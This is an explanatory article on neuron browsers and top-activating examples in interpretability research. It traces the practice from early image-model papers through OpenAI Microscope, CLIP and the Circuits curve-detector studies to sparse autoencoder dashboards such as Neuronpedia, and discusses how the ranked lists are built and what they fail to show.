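# Neuron browsers and top-activating examples, from OpenAI Microscope to sparse autoencoder viewers

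## What does a neuron browser show, and how is its list of top examples made?

A neuron browser is a website or tool with a page for each unit inside a neural network. A unit can be a neuron, a channel of an image model, or a direction that a second network has learned from the first one's activity. The page usually ranks the real images or text passages that activate the unit most strongly, and a reader tries to work out from them what the unit responds to. OpenAI Microscope did this for image models in 2020. Neuronpedia, created by the engineer Johnny Lin, does it for language models and lets users search over 50 million units.

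Lists of top examples are easy to make and read, and they have become the usual way to introduce a unit. It is still an open question whether researchers came to rely on them because tests supported them or because they were convenient. Part of the answer is in how the lists are made.

### Neurons, activations and layers

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a small example. A neuron receives three numbers, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, multiplies them by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the results to get 0.666. It then applies an activation function, in this case ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output, 0.666, is the neuron's activation for that input. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02 from the same three numbers,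 so its activation is zero. Researchers say that a unit "fires" when its activation is above zero or some small threshold.

A layer is a set of neurons that process the previous layer's output in parallel. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes an image classifier with about ten layers of hundreds of neurons each, where an early neuron might respond to a high-contrast vertical line and a later one to a dog's ear.

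In image models of this kind, a neuron applies the same small filter at every position, producing a map of activations across the image. Some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position in it. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation at every token. Most of the neurons that browsers cover are in the part of each layer called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 of these neurons each, or 458,752 in all.

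Neurons don't come with names. Engineers decide how many there are, but training sets their weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs improve. Nothing in that process requires a neuron to match a concept that people have a word for. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers know the arithmetic exactly but still cannot say why it produces the behaviour they see. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) gives "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an example of a finding that doesn't help even an expert. The examples on a browser's page give readers something readable in place of the number 538.

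### From a dataset to a ranked list

The procedure is much the same in every browser:

1. Choose a dataset of images or text passages, and cut long texts to a maximum length.
2. Run the model on each input.
3. Record the activation of every unit at every position or token.
4. Reduce these to one score per unit and input, usually the highest activation anywhere in the input.
5. For each unit, keep the k inputs with the highest scores.
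6. Display them in order, with colour on the tokens or image regions where the activation is high.

Each item in a neuron browser is a dataset example, a real input shown with the activation it causes. The k examples with the highest activations are the unit's top examples. Many browsers surround them with histograms and statistics, and the whole page is then called a dashboard. The first view is what the reader sees before clicking or scrolling.

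Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give the rule in formal terms. Fix one unit, and write a(d, t) for its activation at token t of an input d that is ℓ tokens long. The score of the input is

s(d) = max { a(d, 1), a(d, 2), …, a(d, ℓ) }

and the top-k set T consists of k inputs from the dataset D such that

s(d) ≥ s(d′) for every d in T and every d′ in D outside T.

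An input that just misses the cut and an input on which the unit is silent are equally absent from T.

Making the lists takes little compute because the model has to compute all its activations anyway, so one pass over the dataset covers every unit. A program keeps a running list of the k highest-scoring inputs for each unit. If a new input scores higher than the lowest-scoring input on the list, the program replaces that input with the new one. Otherwise, it discards the new input. If the inputs arrive in random order, replacements soon become rare, because the n-th input gets onto the list with probability k/n.

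*Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, a LessWrong post, ran four million snippets through the model and kept the top 32 for each of the 458,752 neurons. At those numbers, only about 400 snippets enter a neuron's list at any point in the run, counting the first 32. Storing every score would have taken about 1.8 trillion numbers, while the finished lists have fewer than 15 million entries. The lists also saved memory by storing each snippet's position in the dataset instead of its text. The run took about 12 hours on one GPU.

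### Choices that change the list

A unit's top examples can only come from the dataset, so the choice of dataset matters most. To study a chat model trained on web text, Choi and colleagues combined a million chat conversations with a ten-billion-token sample of web pages. Dashboards often use far less text. A Neuronpedia page for Llama 3.1 8B lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens from the SlimPajama dataset, or about 3.1 million tokens. Another, for Google's Gemma 2 2B, lists 36,864 prompts of the same length from the Pile. A kind of text that appears once in ten million tokens will probably be missing from both samples.

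Context length also limits what the top examples can show. If a unit fires only when a passage refers back to something 300 tokens earlier, it won't fire on any 128-token prompt. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a browser for recent language models, allows up to 1,024 tokens per text, while the web passages Choi and colleagues used have 65.

The value of k matters mainly relative to the size of the dataset. Twenty examples are the top 0.2% of 10,000 but the top 0.002% of a million. A bigger dataset with the same k therefore gives a more extreme list, and usually a more uniform-looking one.

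Copies of one text can fill a list. GLUScope's lists hold 16 examples each and include any text at most once, even if the neuron fires strongly at several places in it. This doesn't catch boilerplate that many documents share, which needs a separate filter.

Many recent models have neurons whose activation can be negative, and a list of the highest values misses the negative activations. Choi and colleagues make two lists per neuron, one of the most positive activations and one of the most negative. For one neuron, the most negative activations fall on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, while the most positive list includes phrases like "east coast".

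Gerstner and Schütze found that even two lists can miss a pattern. In these models the activation is the product of two numbers, so a positive activation can come from two positives or two negatives. They looked at a neuron in the last layer of the model OLMo-7B whose output weights favour the word "again". Its strongest positive activations had no obvious pattern. The highest was on "door" and the next was on the end of "volcanoes". The readable pattern was in the cases where both numbers were negative, about 17% of the total. The largest activations in this group often came where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". But none of them exceeded 1.58, and the neuron's activations ranged from −5.12 to 3.48, so a plain ranked list would not have included them.

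Finally, how each input is reduced to one score can reverse a ranking. Suppose a unit reaches 8 on one token of a 100-token passage and 0 on the rest, and stays at 1 throughout another passage. Ranking by the maximum puts the first passage on top (8 against 1), while ranking by the mean puts the second on top (0.08 against 1). Taking the maximum favours units that react to single words. The mean may be a better guide for a unit that tracks a lasting condition, such as the text being computer code. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* instead ranks each snippet by the activation at one fixed token in its middle.

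### What a ranked list can establish

To see the limits, suppose a unit fires on 50,000 of the 1,000,000 snippets in a dataset. Its activation density, the fraction of inputs on which it fires, is 5%. Of those 50,000 snippets, 500 are about dogs and score 8 each. The other 49,500 cover a mixture of topics, such as recipes, court rulings and football results, and score 0.5 each.

| | Snippets | Score | Share of firings | Summed activation | Share of total activation |
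|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 500 | 8 | 1% | 4,000 | 14% |
| Everything else | 49,500 | 0.5 | 99% | 24,750 | 86% |

The top 20 snippets are all about dogs, and so are the top 500. But snippets about dogs account for 1% of the firings and about 14% of the total activation. A random sample of 20 snippets on which the unit fires would contain no dogs about 82% of the time.

The list correctly shows that snippets about dogs activate this unit more strongly than anything else in the dataset. This matters because a neuron's effect on later layers grows with its activation, and this unit's effect is 16 times as large on a snippet about dogs as on a recipe. But the list doesn't show that the unit responds only to dogs, or that a given activation has anything to do with them. An automated explanation, a short description that a language model writes from the top examples, would very likely be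 "dogs" and would also leave out the other text that activates the unit.

The list also leaves out dog snippets on which the unit did not fire. If the dataset has 5,000 snippets about dogs, the unit fired on a tenth of them. Researchers call this fraction the unit's sensitivity, meaning how often it fires on inputs that fit its description. The 20 snippets may also have something else in common, such as the word "breed" or the layout of a pet-shop website, and that may be what makes the unit fire.

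We would have to measure how often real units look like this one. Choi and colleagues relied on top examples because earlier work had found them useful, but they also report that some of the model behaviours they wanted to explain depended on lower activations.

### Feature visualization, polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

For image models, another way to find out what activates a unit is to generate an image that activates it strongly. Dumitru Erhan proposed in 2009 to search among all inputs x of a fixed norm ρ for the one that maximizes the unit's activation h(x), written x* = argmax h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes a practical method. The program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the activation. Without constraints this produces high-frequency static,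 so the method adds penalties, or small random shifts of the image, to favour more natural pictures. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph from the dataset also contains much that is there by chance. The drawback is that one extreme image may show only part of what a unit responds to. One visualization in the article suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, but more varied visualizations pointed to fur texture. The dataset examples, which included a spoon of similar colour and texture, broadly agreed with the second interpretation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) later questioned how reliable such images are.

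Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, unit 4e:55 of the image model InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper rules out a subtle shared property, since the visualizations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things. It suggests that the cause is superposition, in which a network with more features to represent than neurons spreads features across neurons that also represent other features. *NeuronScope* (2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models. A ranked list will reveal such a unit if its different kinds of input activate it about equally strongly. If one kind activates it much more strongly than the others, as with the dogs, the unit appears to have a single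 meaning.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to produce units with one meaning each. It learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and each direction in the set is an SAE feature. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f. In its basic form, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|, where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once. The SAE behind the Llama page on Neuronpedia has 32,768 features for a layer with 4,096 numbers. These features have no labels either, and people usually name one, again, by collecting the inputs that activate it.

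Researchers still disagree about whether browsers should show neurons or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* finds SAE features much more interpretable than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so explaining what a model computes takes no more neurons than features. Both findings can be true, since a few neurons may account for a computation even if each one is hard to describe. Neuronpedia hosts both kinds of unit, and in November 2026 it announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

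## How did top examples move from figures in papers to OpenAI Microscope?

Researchers printed top examples as figures in papers for more than eight years before OpenAI put them on a public website. In some papers the images illustrated something the researchers had already measured, and in others they were most of the evidence.

### Top images in early papers

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could learn to detect faces if nobody told it which images contained them. They trained a nine-layer network for three days on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines. (The network was itself a kind of sparse autoencoder, but it learned directly from images, whereas the SAEs in today's browsers learn from another model's activations.)

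They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, 13,026 of which were faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 activation thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the test images correctly. Answering "not a face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74%.

Le and colleagues also displayed the 48 test images that activated this neuron most strongly, together with an artificial image optimized to activate it. Both showed faces, which they took as confirmation that the neuron had learned the concept. They noted that a list of top images may fit noise and that an optimization may get stuck at a local optimum. The 48 images added little evidence beyond the accuracy figure, because Le and colleagues had picked the neuron for its response to faces in the same test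 set, so faces were likely to top its list. Their retraining experiment was more informative. They removed every training image in which standard software found a face, retrained the network, and saw the best neuron's accuracy fall to 72.5%, about the level of the linear filters.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, relied much more on the pictures. They studied a network trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. For each channel in a random subset, they showed the nine strongest activations in a separate set of ImageNet photographs. They chose nine instead of one so that readers could see how much the input could vary while still activating the channel.

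Each of the nine examples appeared twice, as a plain patch of the photograph and as a reconstruction of the parts that caused the activation. To make the reconstruction, Zeiler and Fergus set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, down to pixels. They called this reversed network a deconvnet. From the pictures, they concluded that the second layer responds to corners and edges, the third to textures, the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses.

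One channel in the fifth layer shows why it helps to have both the photographs and the reconstructions. Its nine photographs seem to have little in common, since the objects in the foreground are all different, but the reconstructions show that the channel was responding to the grass behind them.

Zeiler and Fergus also checked the reconstructions. They took the channel that responded most strongly to an image and recorded its activity as they slid a grey square across the image. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the reconstruction. They considered this a validation of their other visualizations too, but three example images are weak support for that. Their work on AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, is better evidence that looking at units can be useful. Pictures of its first two layers revealed gaps in the patterns its filters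 covered and artefacts from moving the filters in large steps. Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller and halved the step, and the network classified images more accurately.

In the same month, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) proposed a simpler display in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They treated a single unit as if it were an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million image regions, sorted the regions by activation, dropped those that overlapped a higher-scoring one, and displayed the top 16. They did not average the regions because an average would hide the different kinds of input a unit responds to.

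The main figure shows six of the layer's 256 distinct units, which Girshick and colleagues chose as a representative sample. One responds to people, another to text, another to red blobs. One unit has both dog faces and arrays of dots among its top regions, so it looks like an early published example of what researchers now call a polysemantic unit. Girshick and colleagues inferred that the network combines a few units tuned to object classes with a code, spread over many units, for shape, texture, colour and material. But the figure shows only 16 of 10 million regions for each unit, or one in 625,000, and doesn't show how the units respond to the rest.

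### Random directions give coherent lists too

A month later, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported a control experiment on single units that cast doubt on all such figures. The paper is better known for the discovery of adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. The team included Rob Fergus, who had just published the deconvnet pictures, and Dumitru Erhan, who had introduced optimized images in 2009.

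Write φ(x) for the list of activations in one layer when the network processes image x. The top image for neuron i, from a set of images I that the network did not train on, is

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ over x in I

where eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. The inner product ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ is then just the activation of neuron i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v:

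x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩ over x in I

The score is now a sum of all the activations in the layer, weighted by a random vector v. If neurons were the natural units of meaning, we might expect the top images for v to be a jumble.

In "Intriguing properties of neural networks," Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images for individual neurons with those for random directions in a layer's space of activations. They first used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The paper shows a row of top images for each of four neurons and four random directions, and the images in each row resemble one another. One neuron seems to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and the top images for one random direction seem to share a loop at the lower left. The researchers repeated the experiment with AlexNet and photographs from ImageNet, and the rows for random directions again looked meaningful.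 They concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents, and that the information lies in the whole space of activations.

A toy layer with two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose that images of fives, twos and sevens produce activations within 0.2 of the values below. Let v = (0.6, 0.8).

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score along v |
|---|---|---|---|
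| Fives | 4 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Twos | 1 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Sevens | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The top images are all fives for neuron 1 and all twos for neuron 2. They are also all twos for v, because variation within a group can move a score along v by at most 0.28, so the lowest-scoring two (3.52) still scores above the highest-scoring five (3.48). But v is a poor detector of twos, since fives score nearly as high, whereas neuron 2 gives twos about 4 and everything else about 1. The ranked lists for neuron 2 and v look equally good at the top and differ only further down.

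A coherent list of top images is weak evidence that a neuron is a special unit. When a network gives similar images similar activations, many directions in the layer's activation space will have coherent lists, including directions nobody would think of as detectors. This objection applies to Zeiler and Fergus, who pointed to the strong grouping of images within each channel, and to any later browser whose users judge a unit by how uniform its examples look.

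The experiment does not show that neurons and random directions are equally interpretable. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye, and reported no outside raters and no count of how many directions gave coherent rows. They also looked only at the top of the ranking, and acknowledged that this analysis does not explain how a layer behaves on other inputs.

Later measurements went against their stronger claim. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes a test in which researchers applied random rotations to a layer of AlexNet, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. They then measured how well the regions where a unit was active overlapped with regions showing a known concept. Rotation reduced interpretability significantly, and for most concepts the best single neuron matched better than the best mixture. *Feature Visualization*,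 published the same year, reports a similar impression that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. Neurons in these image models therefore do have some special status, though establishing this took a measurement that went beyond the top images.

### Asking people to name the theme

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked people outside the research team to judge the top examples. The team compared two networks with the same design. One had learned to recognize objects from ImageNet, and the other had learned 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from the Places dataset.

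Zhou and colleagues worked out which part of each top image affected a unit by covering small patches of the image, one at a time, at about 5,000 positions, and recording how much the unit's activation changed. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, a unit could in theory respond to a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected it was about 72 pixels wide on average. They then cut the top images down to these regions.

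Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then saw the 60 top segmented images for a unit. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and classified the theme as a colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. To catch careless workers, Zhou and colleagues added three images that produced a strongly negative response in the unit, and accepted an answer only if the worker rejected all three. A unit's precision was the percentage of images that fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

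This was an improvement on one researcher's judgment, but the workers saw only the top of each ranking. High precision here means that a unit's strongest activations share a theme, but the unit may still respond more weakly to many other things. Zhou and colleagues also did not report how workers judged random directions, so the 60% has no baseline.

As a second check, Zhou and colleagues went beyond the top images and ran the networks on 8,220 images from the SUN database, in which people had already outlined and named the objects. They measured how accurately each unit's active region picked out the object that the workers had named for that unit. Many units were very accurate. Of the 256 units in the scene network's last pooling layer, 115 did not detect objects. Among the rest, 15 detected buildings and six each detected a different type of lamp.

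The annotations also provided evidence, which top images alone could not, about why the network detected some objects and not others. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for recognizing a scene. The network had apparently learned to detect objects because they help distinguish scenes, such as a bedroom from a kitchen.

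### An interactive tool

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues released the open-source Deep Visualization Toolbox with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). It had most of the parts of a later neuron browser page. A user ran it on a computer with a webcam and watched the activations of a whole layer change live. The fifth layer of the supplied network, which was very similar to AlexNet, appeared as a grid of 256 small grey maps. Selecting a channel showed an enlarged map, nine optimized images, the nine training images with the highest activations, and deconvnet reconstructions.

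Yosinski and colleagues produced clearer optimized images than earlier ones by making the image slightly more natural after each optimization step, for instance by blurring it or shrinking extreme pixel values. Starting from different random images gave several results for the same channel.

Live input also exposed what the top nine images left out. One channel's top nine were all dog faces, but it also responded to something unrelated, flowers on a blanket in front of the webcam. Yosinski and colleagues noted that studying only the top nine would have missed this, although the optimized images gave a partial hint of it. Another channel's top nine were all human faces, which made it look like a detector of human faces, but it was a more general face detector that also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. The researchers chose which channels to discuss, so we can't infer from these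 two how common such mistakes are, but the problem was known five years before Microscope.

### The case for optimized images

*Feature Visualization* made the fullest argument for favoring optimized images over dataset examples. Its main reason was that photographs, unlike optimized images, contain much that did not cause the activation, such as the foreground objects in Zeiler and Fergus's grass photographs. Ranking the photographs by activation did not show whether those objects or the grass had caused it.

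The other reason was flexibility. With optimization, a researcher can start from an existing image and find how it would have to change for an additional neuron to fire. They can also optimize two neurons together to see how they interact, or track how a unit's preferred image changes during training. A fixed dataset may not contain the images needed to answer such questions.

The article also acknowledged that dataset examples have a big advantage in their diversity. Optimization usually produces one extreme image, whereas a dataset contains many different inputs that cover the whole range of activations. A researcher can see what activates a neuron weakly or moderately as well as strongly. But a page that keeps only the top few examples loses most of this advantage, because it shows only the strongest activations.

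The article places unconstrained optimization at one end of a scale and photographs from a dataset at the other. It puts images optimized with penalties or random shifts in between, along with images optimized with the help of a second network that has learned what photographs look like. The images made with a second network are the most realistic of the optimized images, but it is hard to know what in them came from that network and what came from the model under study.

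These arguments used well-chosen neurons as illustrations. When researchers later tested both kinds of image on people, the results did not favour optimization. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) found that natural examples explained activations to people better than optimized images did. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that optimized images gave people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives did.

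### What Microscope contained

OpenAI released Microscope in mid-April 2020, before either of those results. Its main contributors were Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, and Chris Olah also worked on it. Schubert and Olah had co-written *Feature Visualization*.

The site covered a small set of well-known image models. OpenAI gave their number as eight in one part of its launch post and nine in another, and news reports repeated both figures. They included AlexNet, a version of AlexNet trained on Places, ResNet v2, and InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which won the 2014 ImageNet competition. OpenAI compared them to biology's model organisms, the few species that many laboratories study in detail so that their results can build on one another. Even this small set had hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to text from the site quoted in The Next Web's *Check out these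 gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020). VentureBeat put the number of images in the millions.

A user of Microscope chose a location and a technique. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks* quotes the site's explanation that the location is where you point the microscope and the technique is the lens you attach. A location could be a whole layer, which the site called a node, or one of the hundreds of units inside it. Most techniques worked at only one of these levels.

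Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) lists four techniques:

- Feature visualization, an optimized image for a single unit.
- DeepDream, a technique from 2015 that optimizes an image to excite a whole layer.
- Dataset examples, pieces of training images that gave the unit its largest activations.
- Synthetic tuning curves, which plot how strongly a unit responds to a family of artificial test patterns. The idea comes from neuroscience.

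A neuron's page could combine an optimized image with top examples and, for some neurons, a tuning curve. Only the tuning curve could show weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest. But its inputs were artificial patterns, so it could not show what else in real photographs activated the neuron.

OpenAI gave several reasons for building the site, the first of which was speed. The models and the code for visualizing them were already public, but making the pictures was tedious, and Microscope cut the time it took to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds. OpenAI said this quick feedback helped its researchers discover unexpected units such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where a finely textured area meets a smooth one.

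Another reason was that Microscope gave every neuron its own link. OpenAI's example was a claim that neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 detects cars and is built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Readers could open all three pages at once and judge the claim for themselves. A link also showed which neuron in which model the writer meant, which mattered because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. The pictures can only make this claim plausible, because whether the car detector is built from the other two depends on the weights between them. The Circuits researchers, who studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, later asked for more evidence than pictures.

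OpenAI also wanted to spare other people the computation needed to visualize a whole network systematically, which could take hundreds of GPU hours that a student or small group might not have. Optimized images account for much of this computation because each one needs its own optimization run, while a single pass over a dataset produces top examples for every unit. OpenAI wrote on its website that it also hoped for long-term comparative studies of the same models and for interest from neuroscientists.

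These reasons all concern access, speed and shared reference. OpenAI did not present the launch as the result of tests showing that readers draw correct conclusions from the pictures. That fits the view that convenience drove the practice, but letting outsiders inspect any neuron also makes mistaken claims easier to catch.

### Optimized image first, or top examples first?

Indirect evidence suggests that Microscope's neuron pages opened with optimized images rather than top examples. News reports from the launch list the site's contents but don't describe the layout of a neuron's page. InfoQ lists the optimized images first, then the images that make neurons fire strongly, and then the responses to synthetic patterns. Synced also lists feature visualization first, with dataset examples third.

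OpenAI's launch post focuses even more on optimized images. It shows feature visualizations and credits all the visualizations in Microscope to lucid, an open-source library that OpenAI helped to maintain, but it doesn't mention dataset examples. The press also reacted mainly to the optimized images, and The Next Web considered their dazzling appearance the real attraction.

The launch material, the background of the people who built the site and the computation needed to make the images suggest that the optimized image was Microscope's main feature and the top examples supported it, although the order of items in a news story does not prove their order on a screen. If this is right, the people who built browsers for language models moved top examples to the front rather than copying Microscope's first view.

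### CLIP and the later history of the site

The largest known addition to Microscope, in March 2021, was CLIP, a vision model OpenAI had recently announced that learned from images paired with text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied its neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The best-known neuron responds to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume.

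Top examples played a larger part in this discovery than in Microscope's launch. Petrov had written the code to collect dataset examples for CLIP at scale, and he and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man neuron by looking through them. A photograph, a drawing and a printed word look very different, so one optimized image is a poor way to show what connects them. Goh later developed a version of feature visualization that produces separate images for different facets of a neuron, such as its responses to faces, text or logos.

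OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* announced that Microscope now had pages for every neuron in RN50x4, a version of CLIP. The pages contained feature visualizations, dataset examples and a new item, text feature visualizations, made by searching for text that activates the neuron.

For *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, researchers checked 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer to estimate how many were interpretable. They judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable facets, and 6% were not yet interpretable. The researchers based these judgements on optimized images, top dataset examples and the English words that activated each neuron most when rendered as images. All three show only what activates a neuron most strongly, so the percentages measure how often those extremes looked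 meaningful to the people who had built the tools. The sample included no random directions for comparison.

The same project found signs of neuron behaviour that a ranked list of the highest activations would not show. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to plot how likely different kinds of image were at each level of activation. According to Goh and colleagues' contributions list, he discovered that some neurons change their behaviour distinctly between medium and strong activations, and that negative values, which the network sets to zero before passing them on, are often interpretable.

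For at least one neuron, the researchers also tested what its activation does. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and by forcing it to fire, they could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Top examples cannot provide this kind of evidence because they show only which inputs make a neuron fire, not how its firing affects the model's answer.

Microscope was organized by neuron, so it had no page for some of the information in CLIP. The model can often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lies in a direction across many neurons, or in something more complicated. Szegedy and colleagues had argued in 2013 that single neurons were the wrong place to look. They overstated the case, but this example supported it.

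OpenAI's launch post still links to Microscope, but OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it still maintains the site or has closed it. This matters to readers of that period's papers, which cited the site as a source and relied on its links to identify neurons. Neuron labels such as 4c:447 should remain usable without the site, because the models are public and anyone with the right version of InceptionV1 can look up the neuron and recompute its top examples.

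## How much evidence did the Circuits researchers ask for beyond top examples?

In March 2020, a month before Microscope went online, largely the same group at OpenAI published the first article of Circuits, a project to work out neuron by neuron how InceptionV1 classifies images. The group asked for much more evidence for some neurons than for others. They gave seven arguments, backed by months of experiments, for a family of curve detectors. For neuron 4e:55, which became the standard example of a polysemantic unit, they relied on pictures like those on a Microscope page. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, announced that they had misread the neuron.

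### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to a different orientation, and together they cover nearly the full range. Olah and colleagues chose them as a test case because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepted, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubted. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

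| Argument | What the researchers found | Could a browser page show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimized to activate the neurons consistently contain curves | Yes |
| Dataset examples | Strong activations come from curves at the neuron's orientation, moderate ones from flawed or tilted curves | Yes, if the page also samples moderate activations |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate a neuron near its orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect | Yes, for patterns prepared in advance |
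| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron's activation fades and its neighbour's rises | Only on a page for the whole family |
| Implementation | The weights from the previous layer form a recognizable method for detecting curves | Partly, as a list of the strongest weights |
| Use | Later neurons that receive this output respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes | Partly, as links to those neurons |
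| Handwritten circuit | Weights that the researchers set by hand behaved much like the learned ones | No, a page could only report the result |

Microscope's pages showed feature visualizations, top-activating dataset examples and, for some neurons, synthetic tuning curves. The researchers expected to add weights to the site.

The handwritten circuit is the hardest of these tests to pass by accident. Someone who has misunderstood a neuron can still write a label that fits its top photographs, but they probably couldn't rebuild the neuron from that label. Even so, Olah and colleagues accepted that the seven arguments didn't rule out the neurons also responding to another kind of input, as long as it was rare or activated them only weakly.

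The researchers asked for less evidence for a neuron that seems to detect dog heads in any pose. They considered feature visualization and dataset examples together "already quite a strong argument". The optimized image shows what causes the neuron to fire, and the dataset examples show how it behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else. But a list of top examples would miss a second kind of input that activated the neuron less strongly.

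Olah and colleagues asked for less evidence partly because of the effort involved. A program can draw thousands of curves, but testing a dog detector in the same way takes a 3D model of a dog's head. They hoped that arguments from the weights would supply the missing evidence, since these are no harder to make for dogs than for curves.

### Neuron 3b:379 at every level of activation

The Circuits researchers then tested the curve detectors in detail and did most of the manual work on one of them, 3b:379. This neuron's average value is about −200 before ReLU turns negative values into zero, and only 11% of its values are positive. Strong activations are much rarer, because the positive values follow an exponential distribution, in which each equal step up in activation divides the number of cases by the same factor.

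The researchers sampled images from the neuron's whole range of activations, including values at which it does not fire. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the right orientation, which are all that a list of top examples would have shown. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat, tilted or otherwise flawed. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images with no arcs. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.

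Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly are clocks, and the researchers warned that a reader might take the neuron for a clock detector. To find out what in each image was responsible, they used attribution. They multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379 to get that earlier neuron's contribution. The pictures they then generated from all the contributions showed curves.

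Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. The images came in equal numbers from successive bands of activation. The groups separated cleanly by activation, but the neuron also fired on many images that he had not classified as matching curves, even imperfect ones.

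The researchers looked at attribution pictures for these images and found that many contained subtle curves Cammarata had missed. He had found faint curves hard to judge because, after hundreds of images, he was seeing afterimages of curves. The researchers concluded that the neuron detected subtle curves better than he did. This check is not entirely independent of their hypothesis, though. The previous layer's contribution comes largely from simpler curve and line detectors, so a picture built from it is likely to contain some curves whatever was in the photograph.

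Equal sampling from each band makes strong activations look far more common than they are. To correct for this, the researchers calculated how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's expected activation, which is its average over the dataset. Let p(a) be the probability of activation a, and q(c, a) the fraction of images at that level that belong to group c. The group's share is then

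share(c) = Σ a · p(a) · q(c, a) / Σ a · p(a)

with both sums running over all levels of activation. This is the same as the group's share of total activation.

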